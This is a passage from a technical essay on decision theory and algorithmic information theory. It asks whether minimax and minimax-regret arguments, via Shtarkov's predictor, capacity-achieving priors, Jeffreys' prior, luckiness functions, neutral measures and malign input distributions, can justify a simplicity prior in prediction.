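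| Losses in the four states | Average (Laplace) | Largest loss (Wald) | Midpoint of best and worst (Hurwicz) | Largest regret (Savage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 3 | 2.75 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 0, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the criteria by their general properties. The work circulated as a memorandum, and a version appeared in a book in 1954. Suppes (1955), in *Review of Decision Processes*, reviewed that book and reported that none of the criteria has every property on Milnor's list, and that Milnor characterised each one by a subset of the list. The properties below, most of them Milnor's, show the main differences.

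| Property | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a state into two copies changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every act's loss in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| An act that is never worse than another and sometimes better ranks above it | Yes | No | No | No |

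Laplace's criterion amounts to a uniform prior, and its one failure in the table reflects a familiar problem with such priors, which is that the choice of act can depend on how the states are divided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers an act that pays 8 in one state and 2 in another, and a rival that pays 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4. If we split the second state into two copies, the averages become 4 and 5, so the agent switches to the rival although nothing in the world has changed.

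Gustafsson argues that this objection proves too much. Suppose that in three states X gives (2, 1, 1), Y gives (1, 2, 2) and Z gives (2, 2, 1). X and Y each have the same payoff in the last two states, so if splitting states doesn't matter, we can merge those two. That leaves (2, 1) and (1, 2), which differ only in the labels of the states, so an ignorant agent should be indifferent between X and Y. It should also be indifferent between Y and Z, because they differ only by a swap of two states. It must then be indifferent between X and Z, although Z never gives less than X and sometimes gives more. To avoid this while keeping a consistent ranking, whatever the options, an agent has to let its choices depend on how it divides up the states.

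A simplicity prior partly solves the problem of splitting a hypothesis in two. If specifying either half takes one extra bit, each half gets half the original weight and the total stays the same. But the prior then depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses.

Savage's criterion has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can change the agent's choice among the existing ones even if the agent doesn't choose the new option. In the earlier file example, the pattern code took 1 minute on a patterned file and 10 on a patternless one, and sending the file raw took 7 on either. Without randomising, the minimax regret agent used the code. Now add a method that takes 11 minutes on a patterned file and 1 on a patternless one. The largest regrets become 9 for the code, 6 for sending the file raw and 10 for the new method, so the agent switches from the code to sending the file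 raw. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that does best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if a suitable new option is added.

This is less strange if one thinks of regret as a comparison, since the new method improved the comparator. Later axioms for minimax regret allow the effect but limit it. One axiom in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) requires only that the agent ignore new options that never beat the best old option in any state. Because of this effect, the result of a worst-case defence of a prior can depend on which comparators are allowed.

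*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that if an agent ignores both splits and new options, then under some further assumptions its choice depends only on the best and worst consequences of each act. The paper presents this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's criterion. It could equally count against the assumptions, since the agent has to ignore every consequence between the best and the worst.

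### A prior with a safety limit

In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise for an agent that has a prior but does not fully trust it. The agent sets a limit on its worst-case risk, somewhat above the minimax level, and picks the rule with the lowest average risk among the rules that stay within that limit.

In the earlier problem, an agent guesses between states A and B after an observation that is 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. Suppose the agent's prior gives A a weight of 0.9, and it sets the limit at 0.5.

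| Rule | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes: always guess A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Compromise: guess A after a 1, and with probability 2/7 after a 0 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Minimax | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The compromise rule is also a Bayes rule, but for a weight of 7/9 on A instead of 0.9, so the limit has the same effect as a more cautious prior. An agent could protect a simplicity prior in the same way, but it would still need a reason to start with that prior, because the method works with any other.

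### An adversary without limits

In sequence prediction, the state of nature can be an entire infinite sequence of bits. If nature may choose any sequence, it can always play a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, so the log loss is at least one bit per step. Ryabko (2020) proves this as a lemma for any finite alphabet in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. A predictor that always forecasts 1/2 loses exactly n bits on every sequence of length n, so it is minimax. It is also the only minimax predictor for total log loss at every length, because the probabilities of the 2^n strings sum to at most one. Unless they all equal 2^(−n), some string has a probability below 2^(−n), and nature can choose it.

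The result is the same if nature moves first. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin for each bit, because every forecast then has an expected log loss of at least one bit. The least favourable prior over sequences is therefore the uniform measure, the same prior that kept the agent from learning anything about a history of 1,000 bits. Absolute minimax selects this prior, which makes learning impossible, instead of a simplicity prior.

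Replacing loss with regret doesn't help if the comparator knows the whole sequence. Such a comparator predicts every bit with certainty and loses nothing, so the agent's regret equals its loss. In the gambling example, regret made a difference because even a fully informed agent lost 9.9 in the bad state.

The universal mixture ξ is only slightly worse than minimax in this game. It dominates the uniform measure, so its loss on any n bits is at most n plus a constant, and accepting those few extra bits lets the agent learn any computable pattern. This resembles Hodges and Lehmann's compromise. If the agent caps its worst-case loss at n + 10 bits, it can give the uniform measure a weight of 2^(−10) and the remaining weight to any prior. But a prior that favoured long descriptions would satisfy the cap just as well. Strict minimax therefore rules out the simplicity prior, and minimax up to a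 constant gives no reason to prefer it to its rivals.

### No free lunch

Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003) obtained a related result by averaging over sources. For each string of n bits, Hutter defines a source that reproduces each bit with probability (1 + ε)/2 and flips it otherwise. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, someone who knows the string can guess the source's output with 250 expected errors. Every predictor without access to the string makes 500 expected errors when averaged uniformly over all 2^1000 sources. Hutter calls this "a sort of No-Free-Lunch theorem", meaning that all methods tie when one averages uniformly over the possibilities. It also gives a worst-case bound, since a predictor that averages 500 expected errors must make at least 500 on some source.

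Equal weights on Hutter's sources produce data that look exactly like fair coin tosses, so a uniform average over those sources is nature's best strategy again. People sometimes treat this average as a neutral test of prediction methods, but anyone who adopts it is almost certain that the data have no pattern, because only a tiny fraction of long strings have a description much shorter than themselves.

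The result is very different if nature is restricted to a known list of 1,024 sequences. The agent gives them equal weight and predicts each bit by majority vote among the sequences that still fit the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining sequences, so the agent makes at most ten mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Hutter shows that no deterministic predictor can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes if the list contains one sequence for every possible ten-bit beginning.

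This restriction still gives no advantage to simple sequences. Under log loss, the mixture's total loss on a listed sequence approaches minus the logarithm of that sequence's weight. Equal weights minimize the largest such loss, however long the descriptions are. An infinite list cannot have equal weights, and no predictor has a finite worst-case total loss on it.

### Computable opponents

The most common restriction is that nature's sequence must be computable. This excludes nothing over a fixed number of steps, because every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, such as the string followed by zeros. The fair coin therefore remains minimax over any fixed number of steps. The restriction matters only if the agent cares about the unlimited future. On a computable sequence whose shortest program has K bits, the universal mixture's total loss is at most K bits plus a constant,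 but K has no upper limit across computable sequences.

An agent that must be computable does worse. By the diagonal argument given earlier, for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence that always takes the bit the predictor considers less probable, up to a small approximation error. If the error at step t is at most 2^(−t), the errors reduce the predictor's total loss by less than three bits, so it loses more than n − 3 bits after n steps, compared with n bits for the fair coin. Every computable predictor therefore does almost as badly as the fair coin, or worse, on some computable sequence. Another computable predictor that contains the program for that sequence can predict it easily, but no computable predictor can predict all such sequences well.

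The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct an inductive logic, which would measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam concluded that no computable method of this sort can learn every computable regularity.

In 2006 the computer scientist Shane Legg bounded the complexity of a sequence that defeats a given predictor. The program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so it is at most a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. It follows that a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a program of up to k bits must have a complexity of at least about k bits.

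Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this size exist. Such a predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to k bits that print forever. Storing h takes about k bits, and specifying k brings the predictor's total length to k plus a term of order log k. Before each guess, the predictor runs all the programs of up to k bits until h of them have printed far enough to include the next bit. Programs that print only finitely many bits eventually drop out, and from then on the predictor follows the first remaining program that fits the data.

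Proving that a given predictor has this ability is harder. A short program could search a formal system's proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to k, and then output that predictor. The predictor's complexity would then be only about log k, which contradicts the lower bound when k is large. So beyond some value of k, a sound formal system contains no such proof, even though such predictors exist.

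### What could justify a limit

Ryabko concludes that no predictor can have a non-trivial guarantee without an assumption about either the source of the data or the comparator. In a realizable problem, nature has to choose a source from the agent's set of hypotheses. In a non-realizable problem, nature can choose any source, and the agent tries to predict nearly as well as the best predictor in a chosen set. Anyone who defends simplicity by minimax has to accept one of these limits and justify it separately.

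Hutter considers it a very weak assumption that the source is computable, or at least semicomputable, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired accuracy. Ryabko instead calls the computability of all the world's probabilities a philosophical premise that one may or may not accept. Even if Hutter is right, computability alone doesn't support a preference for short programs over long ones. A cap on program length doesn't either, because it leaves a finite list of sequences, and the minimax weights for such a list under log loss are equal.

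The weights depend on description length if the agent is allowed to lose more on sequences with longer programs, for instance one extra bit for each bit of program. This larger allowance for complex sequences needs a justification. If the justification is that complex sequences are less likely to occur, it again assumes that the world is simple.

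## Minimax regret in coding and prediction, 1964 to 1997

The universal mixture ξ already allows more regret on complex sources, since its regret is at most one bit for each bit in the source's shortest program. Solomonoff published a proof of this bound in 1978, 14 years after proposing the predictor. Meanwhile, information theorists were studying how to compress data from an unknown source. This is an equivalent problem, because a code that uses L(x) bits for a string x corresponds to a predictor that gives x a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The extra bits a code uses, compared with the best code for the source, are the predictor's regret under log loss. They worked out which prior minimises the worst-case regret, and it is not a simplicity prior.

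### Solomonoff's bound

Suppose a computable source μ generates the data and the agent predicts with ξ. The agent's regret on a string x is the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x). By domination, this ratio is never more than 2^(K(μ)), so

expected regret = E[log(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ K(μ) bits

for strings of any length. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, writes the bound as K(μ) ln 2 because natural logarithms measure loss in units of about 1.44 bits. For an arbitrary prior, the same argument gives log(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source.

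A limit on total regret also limits the errors in single predictions. Log loss adds up over time, so the total regret is the sum of the regrets at each step. Measured in nats, the expected regret at a step is at least the squared distance between the agent's probabilities and the true ones. The squared distances therefore sum to at most K(μ) ln 2 in expectation. If μ has a program of 100 bits, this limit is about 69. A prediction that is off by at least 0.1 contributes at least 0.02, because the probabilities of both possible bits are wrong, so the agent makes at most about 3,500 such predictions in expectation, however long it runs. The proof in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* follows the same steps and requires μ to be a true probability measure, meaning that its sequences never stop.

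If the source always produces the same sequence, the agent's total log loss is at most K(μ). An agent that guesses the more probable bit incurs at least one bit of log loss whenever it guesses wrong, so if a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes.

Other losses have weaker guarantees. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that for any loss between 0 and 1 per step, the square roots of the two agents' total expected losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). With the 100-bit source, if the agent that knows μ loses 10,000 in total, the agent that uses ξ loses at most about 12,500. The regret can keep growing, but it becomes a negligible share of the total loss.

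### Experts instead of a true source

The bound for log loss does not need a true source. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows in three lines, a mixture of hypotheses P₁, P₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … satisfies

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log Pᵢ(x) + log(1/wᵢ)

on every string x. This is domination again, and it holds even if an opponent picks the data. The hypotheses don't have to be candidates for the truth either. They can be weather forecasters, and researchers call this setting prediction with expert advice. De Santis, Markowsky and Wegman (1988), in *Learning Probabilistic Prediction Functions*, were among the first to study it. An agent that gives equal weight to 1,024 forecasters ends up at most ten bits behind the best of them, after a week or a century.

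*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states a version for other losses. After each step, the agent multiplies expert i's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the positive number η sets how fast it learns. For suitably curved losses, including log loss, its regret to expert i is at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ). For log loss in natural units with η = 1, this update is Bayes' theorem. *How to Use Expert Advice* shows that when loss is instead the number of mistakes, the smallest achievable regret grows like the square root of the best expert's number of mistakes.

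The best expert in hindsight is harder to match than the true source. If a fair coin lands heads in seven of ten flips, an expert that always gave heads a probability of 0.7 assigned that sequence more than twice the probability it has under the fair coin.

In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov found the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret to the best expert, for an agent that knows the number of steps in advance. Let M(x) be the highest probability that any expert gives to a string x of that length, and let S be the sum of M(x) over all such strings. Shtarkov's predictor gives x a probability of M(x)/S, so its regret is log S on every string. Probabilities can't sum to more than one, so any other predictor gives some string a lower probability than Shtarkov's does, and its regret on that string exceeds log S. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) gives a short proof along these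 lines.

Suppose the experts are all the possible biases of a coin, and the agent predicts two tosses. A coin that always lands heads makes two heads certain, and one that always lands tails makes two tails certain. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have a probability of at most 1/4 under any bias. So S is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, and the minimax regret is log 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. Shtarkov's predictor gives two heads a probability of 0.4, but if the agent plans for three tosses, the predictor gives heads on the first two a probability of about 0.397. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, points out that the solutions for different lengths generally don't form a single random process. Ryabko proposes mixing the solutions for all lengths, with weights proportional to 1/n², which adds about 2 log n bits to the regret.

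### The least favourable prior and channel capacity

Now return to the true source as comparator, and let nature choose it. The agent commits to a predictor Q and suffers an expected regret of D(P‖Q) against each source P. This quantity is called relative entropy, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. If nature picks the source at random from a prior w, let P_w be the corresponding mixture. Then every predictor Q satisfies

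average regret of Q = I(w) + D(P_w‖Q)

where I(w) is the average regret of the mixture itself. The second term disappears only when Q is the mixture, so the mixture is the Bayes rule for w. Nature therefore wants the prior that makes I(w) as large as possible.

I(w) is also the mutual information between source and data, the average number of bits the data reveal about which source produced them. Source and data can be treated as the input and output of a communication channel, where a sender chooses the source and a receiver sees only the data. The largest possible value of I(w) is the capacity of this channel, the most information that can get through. The redundancy-capacity theorem states that the minimax expected regret equals this capacity. If a prior achieves the capacity, it is least favourable, and an agent can achieve the minimax regret by predicting with the mixture under that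 prior. *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* credits Lee Davisson with the connection to capacity and Robert Gallager with the proof that it makes no difference who moves first. Boris Ryabko also published the result, in 1979.

*Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) gives an example with two sources and a single observed bit. One source always outputs 0 and the other tosses a fair coin. The capacity-achieving prior gives the constant source 3/5 and the coin 2/5, so the agent predicts a 1 with probability 1/5. Its regret against the constant source is log(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits. Its regret against the coin is ½ log(0.5/0.2) + ½ log(0.5/0.8), which is equal, so the prediction satisfies the earlier test for a minimax rule. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) calls the minimax regret the "radius" of the set of sources, with the minimax predictor at the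 centre.

The constant source happens to be simpler, but its larger weight depends only on the probabilities. As the agent sees more bits, the two sources become almost perfectly distinguishable, the capacity approaches one bit, and the prior approaches equal weights.

Gallager's theorem covered observations from a finite set of symbols. Haussler (1996), in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy*, extended it to data from any complete separable metric space, which includes real numbers and infinite sequences. For finitely many sources, Haussler separates two convex sets with a hyperplane, as in the proofs for Wald's game. For infinitely many sources, the proof compares the regret that nature can force by moving first with the regret that the agent can guarantee by moving first. If the sources spread out without limit, both are infinite. Otherwise, suppose the agent's regret were larger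 than nature's. Then, for any level between the two, every mixture has a regret above that level against some source. By compactness, finitely many of the sources are enough for this to hold for every mixture. The finite theorem then gives nature a prior on those sources that forces a regret of at least the chosen level, which contradicts the assumption that nature could only force less.

So the agent always has a minimax predictor that is either a mixture or a limit of mixtures. This is a strong reason to predict with a prior, even if the agent doesn't believe that nature chose the source at random.

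A minimax guarantee might be of little use if only one strange source causes the worst case. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) reports a result of Neri Merhav and Meir Feder that addresses this concern. Whatever predictor the agent uses, its regret is at least close to the minimax value for most sources. But, as Haussler explains, "most" means most of the weight under priors that are nearly least favourable. Someone who thinks simple sources are more likely would weight them differently.

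### Jeffreys' prior for smooth families

Many statistical models are families of sources with a continuous parameter, such as coins with every possible bias. In such a family, n observations typically determine the parameter to within about 1/√n, so the agent can't tell a source from its close neighbours. The Fisher information J(θ) measures how easily data distinguish the parameter θ from nearby values. For a prior with density w(θ) and d parameters, the regret against θ is approximately

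(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log(√(det J(θ)) / w(θ))

when n is large. The agent can lower its regret at one θ by raising the density there, but this lowers the density and raises the regret somewhere else. The worst case is smallest when the second term is the same everywhere, which requires a density proportional to √(det J(θ)). This is Jeffreys' prior, which the statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed in 1946 because it does not depend on how one chooses to express the parameter.

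Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, set out the exact result, which Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved for independent observations. If the parameters lie in a compact set that stays away from the boundary of the family, the minimax expected regret is

(d/2) log(n/2πe) + log ∫ √(det J(θ)) dθ

plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Jeffreys' prior is thus asymptotically least favourable. Clarke and Ghosal, in *High dimensional reference priors*, trace a version of this back to Ibragimov and Hasminskii in 1973. They also recount how José Bernardo gave the prior a friendlier interpretation in 1979. Since it maximises mutual information, it is the prior from which a statistician expects to learn the most. Nature as an opponent and a statistician who wants to learn from the data would choose the same prior.

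For a coin with bias θ, Jeffreys' density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). It is lowest at θ = 1/2, where it is about 0.64, and rises toward θ = 0 and θ = 1, where a small change in bias is easier to detect. At θ = 0.01 it is about 3.2. After 1,000 tosses, the minimax expected regret is about 4.6 bits. The minimax regret against the best bias in hindsight is about 5.3 bits.

Jeffreys' prior isn't quite minimax at the ends of the interval and needs extra weight near 0 and 1. Takeuchi and Barron also show that it can fail even in the interior of some families when the comparator is the best parameter in hindsight. For those families, no prior on the original sources is asymptotically minimax, and the agent must give a little weight to sources outside the family. The result also doesn't describe short experiments. For a single toss of a coin with an unknown bias, nature's best prior puts half its weight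 on "always heads" and half on "always tails", since the toss then gives a full bit of information about the source.

Jeffreys' prior does not depend on description length. The fair coin's bias, θ = 1/2, has one of the shortest descriptions, but Jeffreys' prior has its lowest density there. A simplicity prior puts positive weight on exactly θ = 1/2, so its regret against a fair coin stays below a constant. Under Jeffreys' prior, that regret keeps growing and reaches about 9.6 bits after a million tosses. But the weight on the fair coin leaves less for other biases, and the simplicity prior has higher regret than Jeffreys' prior for some biases without short descriptions. Jeffreys' prior is therefore better by the minimax criterion, which compares priors only by their highest regret.

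### Four hypotheses with nothing in common

The role of the weights is easiest to see when the hypotheses don't overlap. Suppose each of four hypotheses predicts a different pair of bits with certainty. If hypothesis i is right, it loses nothing, and the mixture loses log(1/wᵢ). The expert bound is exact in this case because the other hypotheses give the data zero probability.

| Hypothesis | Predicts | Regret with equal weights | Regret with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
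|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 01 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 4 | 11 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Worst case | | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Equal weights are the only minimax choice, because any other weights give some hypothesis less than 1/4. Shtarkov's sum is 4 and the channel's capacity is log 4, so both versions of minimax regret are two bits. If the first hypothesis has a one-bit description and the last two have three-bit descriptions, the second set of weights is a simplicity prior, and its worst-case regret is one bit higher.

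With infinitely many such hypotheses, the weights of any prior approach zero along the list, so log(1/wᵢ) has no upper limit. Every prior is therefore minimax, as in the earlier game of guessing a number. Hutter says that indifference, symmetry and minimax usually fail on classes of this size, and uses Occam's razor to choose the weights.

Some priors are still much better than others for particular purposes. Ryabko considers a list in which hypothesis k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever. One prior gives hypothesis k a weight proportional to 1/k², and the other gives it 2^(−k). The regret for k = 1,000 is about 21 bits with the first prior and 1,000 bits with the second, while for k = 3 it is about 3.9 and 3 bits. If the data are zeros forever, which no hypothesis on the list predicts, the first prior loses only about log n bits after n steps. The second loses n − 1 bits, just one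 fewer than a fair coin. The minimax criterion doesn't favor either prior, because both have infinite worst-case regret against the list.

### Description length as an allowance

The agent can get a finite worst case by letting its guarantee vary across hypotheses. Suppose it grants hypothesis i an allowance of aᵢ bits and minimises the worst excess, which is the regret minus the allowance. In the example with four hypotheses, let the allowances equal the description lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

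| Hypothesis | Allowance | Excess with equal weights | Excess with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 bits | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 bits | −1 | 0 |
| Worst case | | 1 | 0 |

The simplicity weights are now the only minimax choice, even for an infinite list. But any other prior would also be the only minimax choice if the allowances matched it.

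To prove this, take any prior w that gives each hypothesis a positive weight, and set the allowance for hypothesis i to log(1/wᵢ). The hypotheses predict different data, each with certainty. A rival predictor gives the data of hypothesis i some probability qᵢ, so its excess there is

log(1/qᵢ) − log(1/wᵢ) = log(wᵢ/qᵢ)

The mixture under w has qᵢ = wᵢ and zero excess against every hypothesis. A rival predictor can do as well only if every qᵢ is at least wᵢ. Since the wᵢ sum to one and the qᵢ can't sum to more, every qᵢ must then equal wᵢ. Any other predictor therefore has a positive excess against some hypothesis. The proof also works for random sources whose possible data never overlap, with qᵢ as the probability that the rival gives to all the data source i can produce. To do as well as the mixture, the rival must then also match each source's own probabilities, since any mismatch adds to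 its regret.

If the allowances aᵢ are fixed first, the minimax weights are proportional to 2^(−aᵢ), and the worst excess is the logarithm of the sum of these terms. If all four hypotheses have an allowance of zero, the sum is 4, the weights are equal and the worst excess is two bits, which is the ordinary minimax solution. For an infinite list of hypotheses, the sum must be finite. An allowance of log k for the kth hypothesis is too small, because the sum of 1/k is infinite, but 2 log k is enough.

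This requirement forces a slight preference for simplicity. There are only finitely many descriptions below any given length, and the weights must approach zero, so all hypotheses with sufficiently long descriptions get small weights. But the requirement doesn't limit how long those descriptions must be, so even the earlier prior, which gives most of its weight to a single million-bit program, meets it.

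The argument also extends to finitely many overlapping hypotheses, with expected regret against the true source. The mixture's regret against hypothesis i is then D(Pᵢ‖P_w), which may be less than log(1/wᵢ). If we set each hypothesis's allowance to this regret, the mixture has zero excess against every hypothesis. By the identity behind the redundancy-capacity theorem, any other predictor Q has an average excess, weighted by w, of D(P_w‖Q). This is positive, so Q has a positive excess against at least one hypothesis. Every prior with positive weights therefore yields a minimax predictor for some set of allowances.

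Statisticians call these allowances luckiness functions, a term from minimum description length theory, which chooses statistical models by how well they compress data. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) defines a "luckiness regret" against the best hypothesis in hindsight and finds the minimax predictor by Shtarkov's method of making the regret equal for all data. When hypotheses overlap, this predictor is generally not a mixture of them. Suppose the constant source and the fair coin each have an allowance of one bit, and the agent sees one bit of data. The minimax predictor gives 0 a probability of 2/3, whereas the equal mixture gives it 3/4. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) shows that if the agent instead minimises a suitably averaged luckiness regret, the only best predictor is the mixture weighted by the luckiness function.

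Statisticians have a practical reason to use unequal allowances, since Shtarkov's sum is infinite for many common models. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) introduces luckiness for this case. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) compares choosing the allowances to choosing a prior and says the choice often has a subjective element. A statistician may choose them for purely pragmatic reasons, to do well sooner on some kinds of data even if that means learning more slowly from others. For parametric models, the paper recommends a default that depends on the first few data points. None of these considerations gives a hypothesis a smaller allowance just because it is simple.

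Data compression suggests a better reason for making the allowance equal to description length. Suppose the comparator must send its data to someone who does not know which hypothesis it is using. It must first send a description of the hypothesis, which takes L bits, and then the data encoded with that hypothesis. It is only fair to count both parts in the comparator's total. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret against this comparator gives each non-overlapping hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^(−L).

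But the sender and receiver must agree in advance on a language for describing hypotheses, and the correspondence between codes and probabilities applies to this language too. For any prior w, there is a language that describes hypothesis i in log(1/wᵢ) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Equal weights on four hypotheses correspond to four two-bit names, and a prior that favours million-bit programs corresponds to a language with short names for them. So adding the description length to the comparator's loss turns the choice of prior into a choice of language. Kolmogorov complexity restricts that choice to universal computers, whose description lengths agree up to a constant, and Hutter's theorem on the weights 2^(−K) relies on this restriction. The minimax argument works equally well with any other language.

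## When average cost equals worst cost, 1976 to 2009

Research on the speed of algorithms also led to a simplicity prior, separately from coding theory, which had left the choice of language open. If an algorithm's inputs come from the universal distribution m, its average running time is about as long as its worst running time. This makes m close to the worst possible distribution for every algorithm at once, so nature could use it against any of them.

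Li and Vitányi proved this theorem about m, presenting it in 1989 and publishing the full version in 1992. It relies on Leonid Levin's theory of m. Levin had also found another kind of all-purpose distribution in the 1970s, called a neutral measure.

### A measure that no outcome can refute

Suppose an agent announces a probability measure for infinite bit sequences, and nature then picks a sequence to discredit it. A randomness test t(ω, P) scores how badly a sequence ω fits a measure P. Scores are never negative, and their average under P is at most 1. If P is true, the probability of a score of 1,000 or more is therefore at most 1/1,000, so such a score is strong evidence against P. A computer must also be able to approximate the score from below, given ever better approximations to ω and P. There is a universal test of this kind, which is at least a positive constant times any other,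 where the constant may depend on the other test.

A measure is neutral if every sequence gets a finite score in the universal test. Levin proved that neutral measures exist, and that under one of them no sequence scores above 1. Gács explains that no outcome could then refute the hypothesis that this measure generated the data. Levin's theorem dates from 1976, though *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) dates it to 1973 and notes that Levin left out most of the proof.

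*Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) gives a full proof. For two sequences, ω₁ and ω₂, the measures that mix them form a line segment, with all the weight on ω₁ at one end and all on ω₂ at the other. The average score under any mixture is at most 1, so at least one of the sequences with positive weight scores at most 1. The mixtures under which ω₁ scores at most 1 form a closed set containing the ω₁ end, and the mixtures under which ω₂ scores at most 1 form a closed set containing the ω₂ end. Together the two sets cover the segment. A segment can't be divided into two separate closed pieces, so the sets overlap, and any mixture in the overlap gives both sequences a score of at most 1.

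With three sequences the segment becomes a triangle, and with more it becomes a higher-dimensional simplex. Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result also used to prove Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, shows that the sets still have a common point. Compactness then extends the result from finite lists to all sequences at once.

Canel's version makes the fixed point explicit. A test takes a measure and constructs a semimeasure that serves as a rival explanation of the data. Canel maps each measure to the set of measures that are at least as large as its rival on every string. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some measure belongs to its own set, so no data can favour the rival over it.

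A neutral measure may not exist if the space is not compact. The whole numbers have none, because a test can score each number by how far it lies in the tail of the distribution, and these scores have no upper limit. For a similar reason, nature had no least favourable prior in the earlier game of guessing a whole number.

A neutral measure also can't be computable. For any computable measure, the diagonal argument gives a computable sequence whose beginnings become ever less probable. A test designed to detect this sequence gives it an unbounded score.

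The distribution m is not computable either, but it still isn't neutral. Adding a point at infinity to the whole numbers makes neutral measures possible, but *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* proves that none of them is lower semicomputable on the numbers, as m is. For a computable measure P, −log P(x) − K(x) equals the logarithm of the universal test's score, up to a constant. Replacing P with m gives zero for every x, up to a constant. This substitution isn't valid, because the formula requires a computable measure, but it gives a heuristic sense in which every outcome looks random relative to m.

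A neutral measure would make a good predictor. Canel points out that it dominates every semimeasure that a computer with access to the neutral measure could approximate from below. These include the universal mixture ξ, so an agent that predicts with a neutral measure loses at most a constant number of bits more than one that uses ξ. But neutrality doesn't settle the choice of prior, because the universal test is a weighted sum of other tests, and the weights depend on the order in which those tests are listed. Different orders can lead to different neutral measures.

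### The slowest input of each length

Quicksort is a standard algorithm for sorting a list. It picks one item as a pivot, splits the others into those smaller and those larger than the pivot, and sorts both groups the same way. On a randomly ordered list of n items, it takes about n log n steps. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, one of the groups is always empty and the time grows like n². For a million items, that is roughly a trillion steps instead of 20 million.

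Li and Vitanyi compare an algorithm's longest running time on inputs of length n, written T(n), with its average time when m provides inputs of that length. They prove that for any algorithm that halts on every input, there is a constant c such that

average time under m ≥ T(n)/c

for every n. The average can't exceed the maximum, so the two grow at the same rate. The proof has four steps.

1. Run the algorithm on every input of length n and find the slowest, taking the alphabetically first if there is a tie. Call this input w. The search may take an enormous amount of time, but it always finishes.
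2. Define a distribution P that gives w all the probability that m gives to inputs of length n, and gives the other inputs of that length none. P is lower semicomputable, because a computer can find w and can approximate m's total from below.
3. By domination, m(w) is at least P(w)/c, where c is about 2^(K(P)). So w has at least 1/c of the probability that m gives to its length.
4. The input w therefore contributes at least T(n)/c to the average. The other inputs can't reduce this, because running times are never negative.

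The program for P consists of the algorithm and a fixed search routine, so K(P) exceeds the algorithm's complexity by at most a constant.

Kobayashi (1993), in *On Malign Input Distributions for Algorithms*, rewrites the proof in terms of programs. An h-bit instruction, added to any program that prints a string of length n, makes it print w, the slowest input of that length, instead. Under the coin-toss definition of m, the probability of w is therefore at least about 2^(−h) times the total probability of all strings of length n.

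This argument brings in simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. If an algorithm has a short program, its slowest input also has a short description, "the slowest input of length n for this algorithm". Quicksort's slowest input has an even shorter one, because it is a sorted list, which is about the easiest list to describe. Li and Vitanyi also show that an input on which Quicksort takes quadratic time can't be a typical random string. Such inputs are so rare that one can specify any of them by its position in a list of such inputs, which saves close to log n bits.

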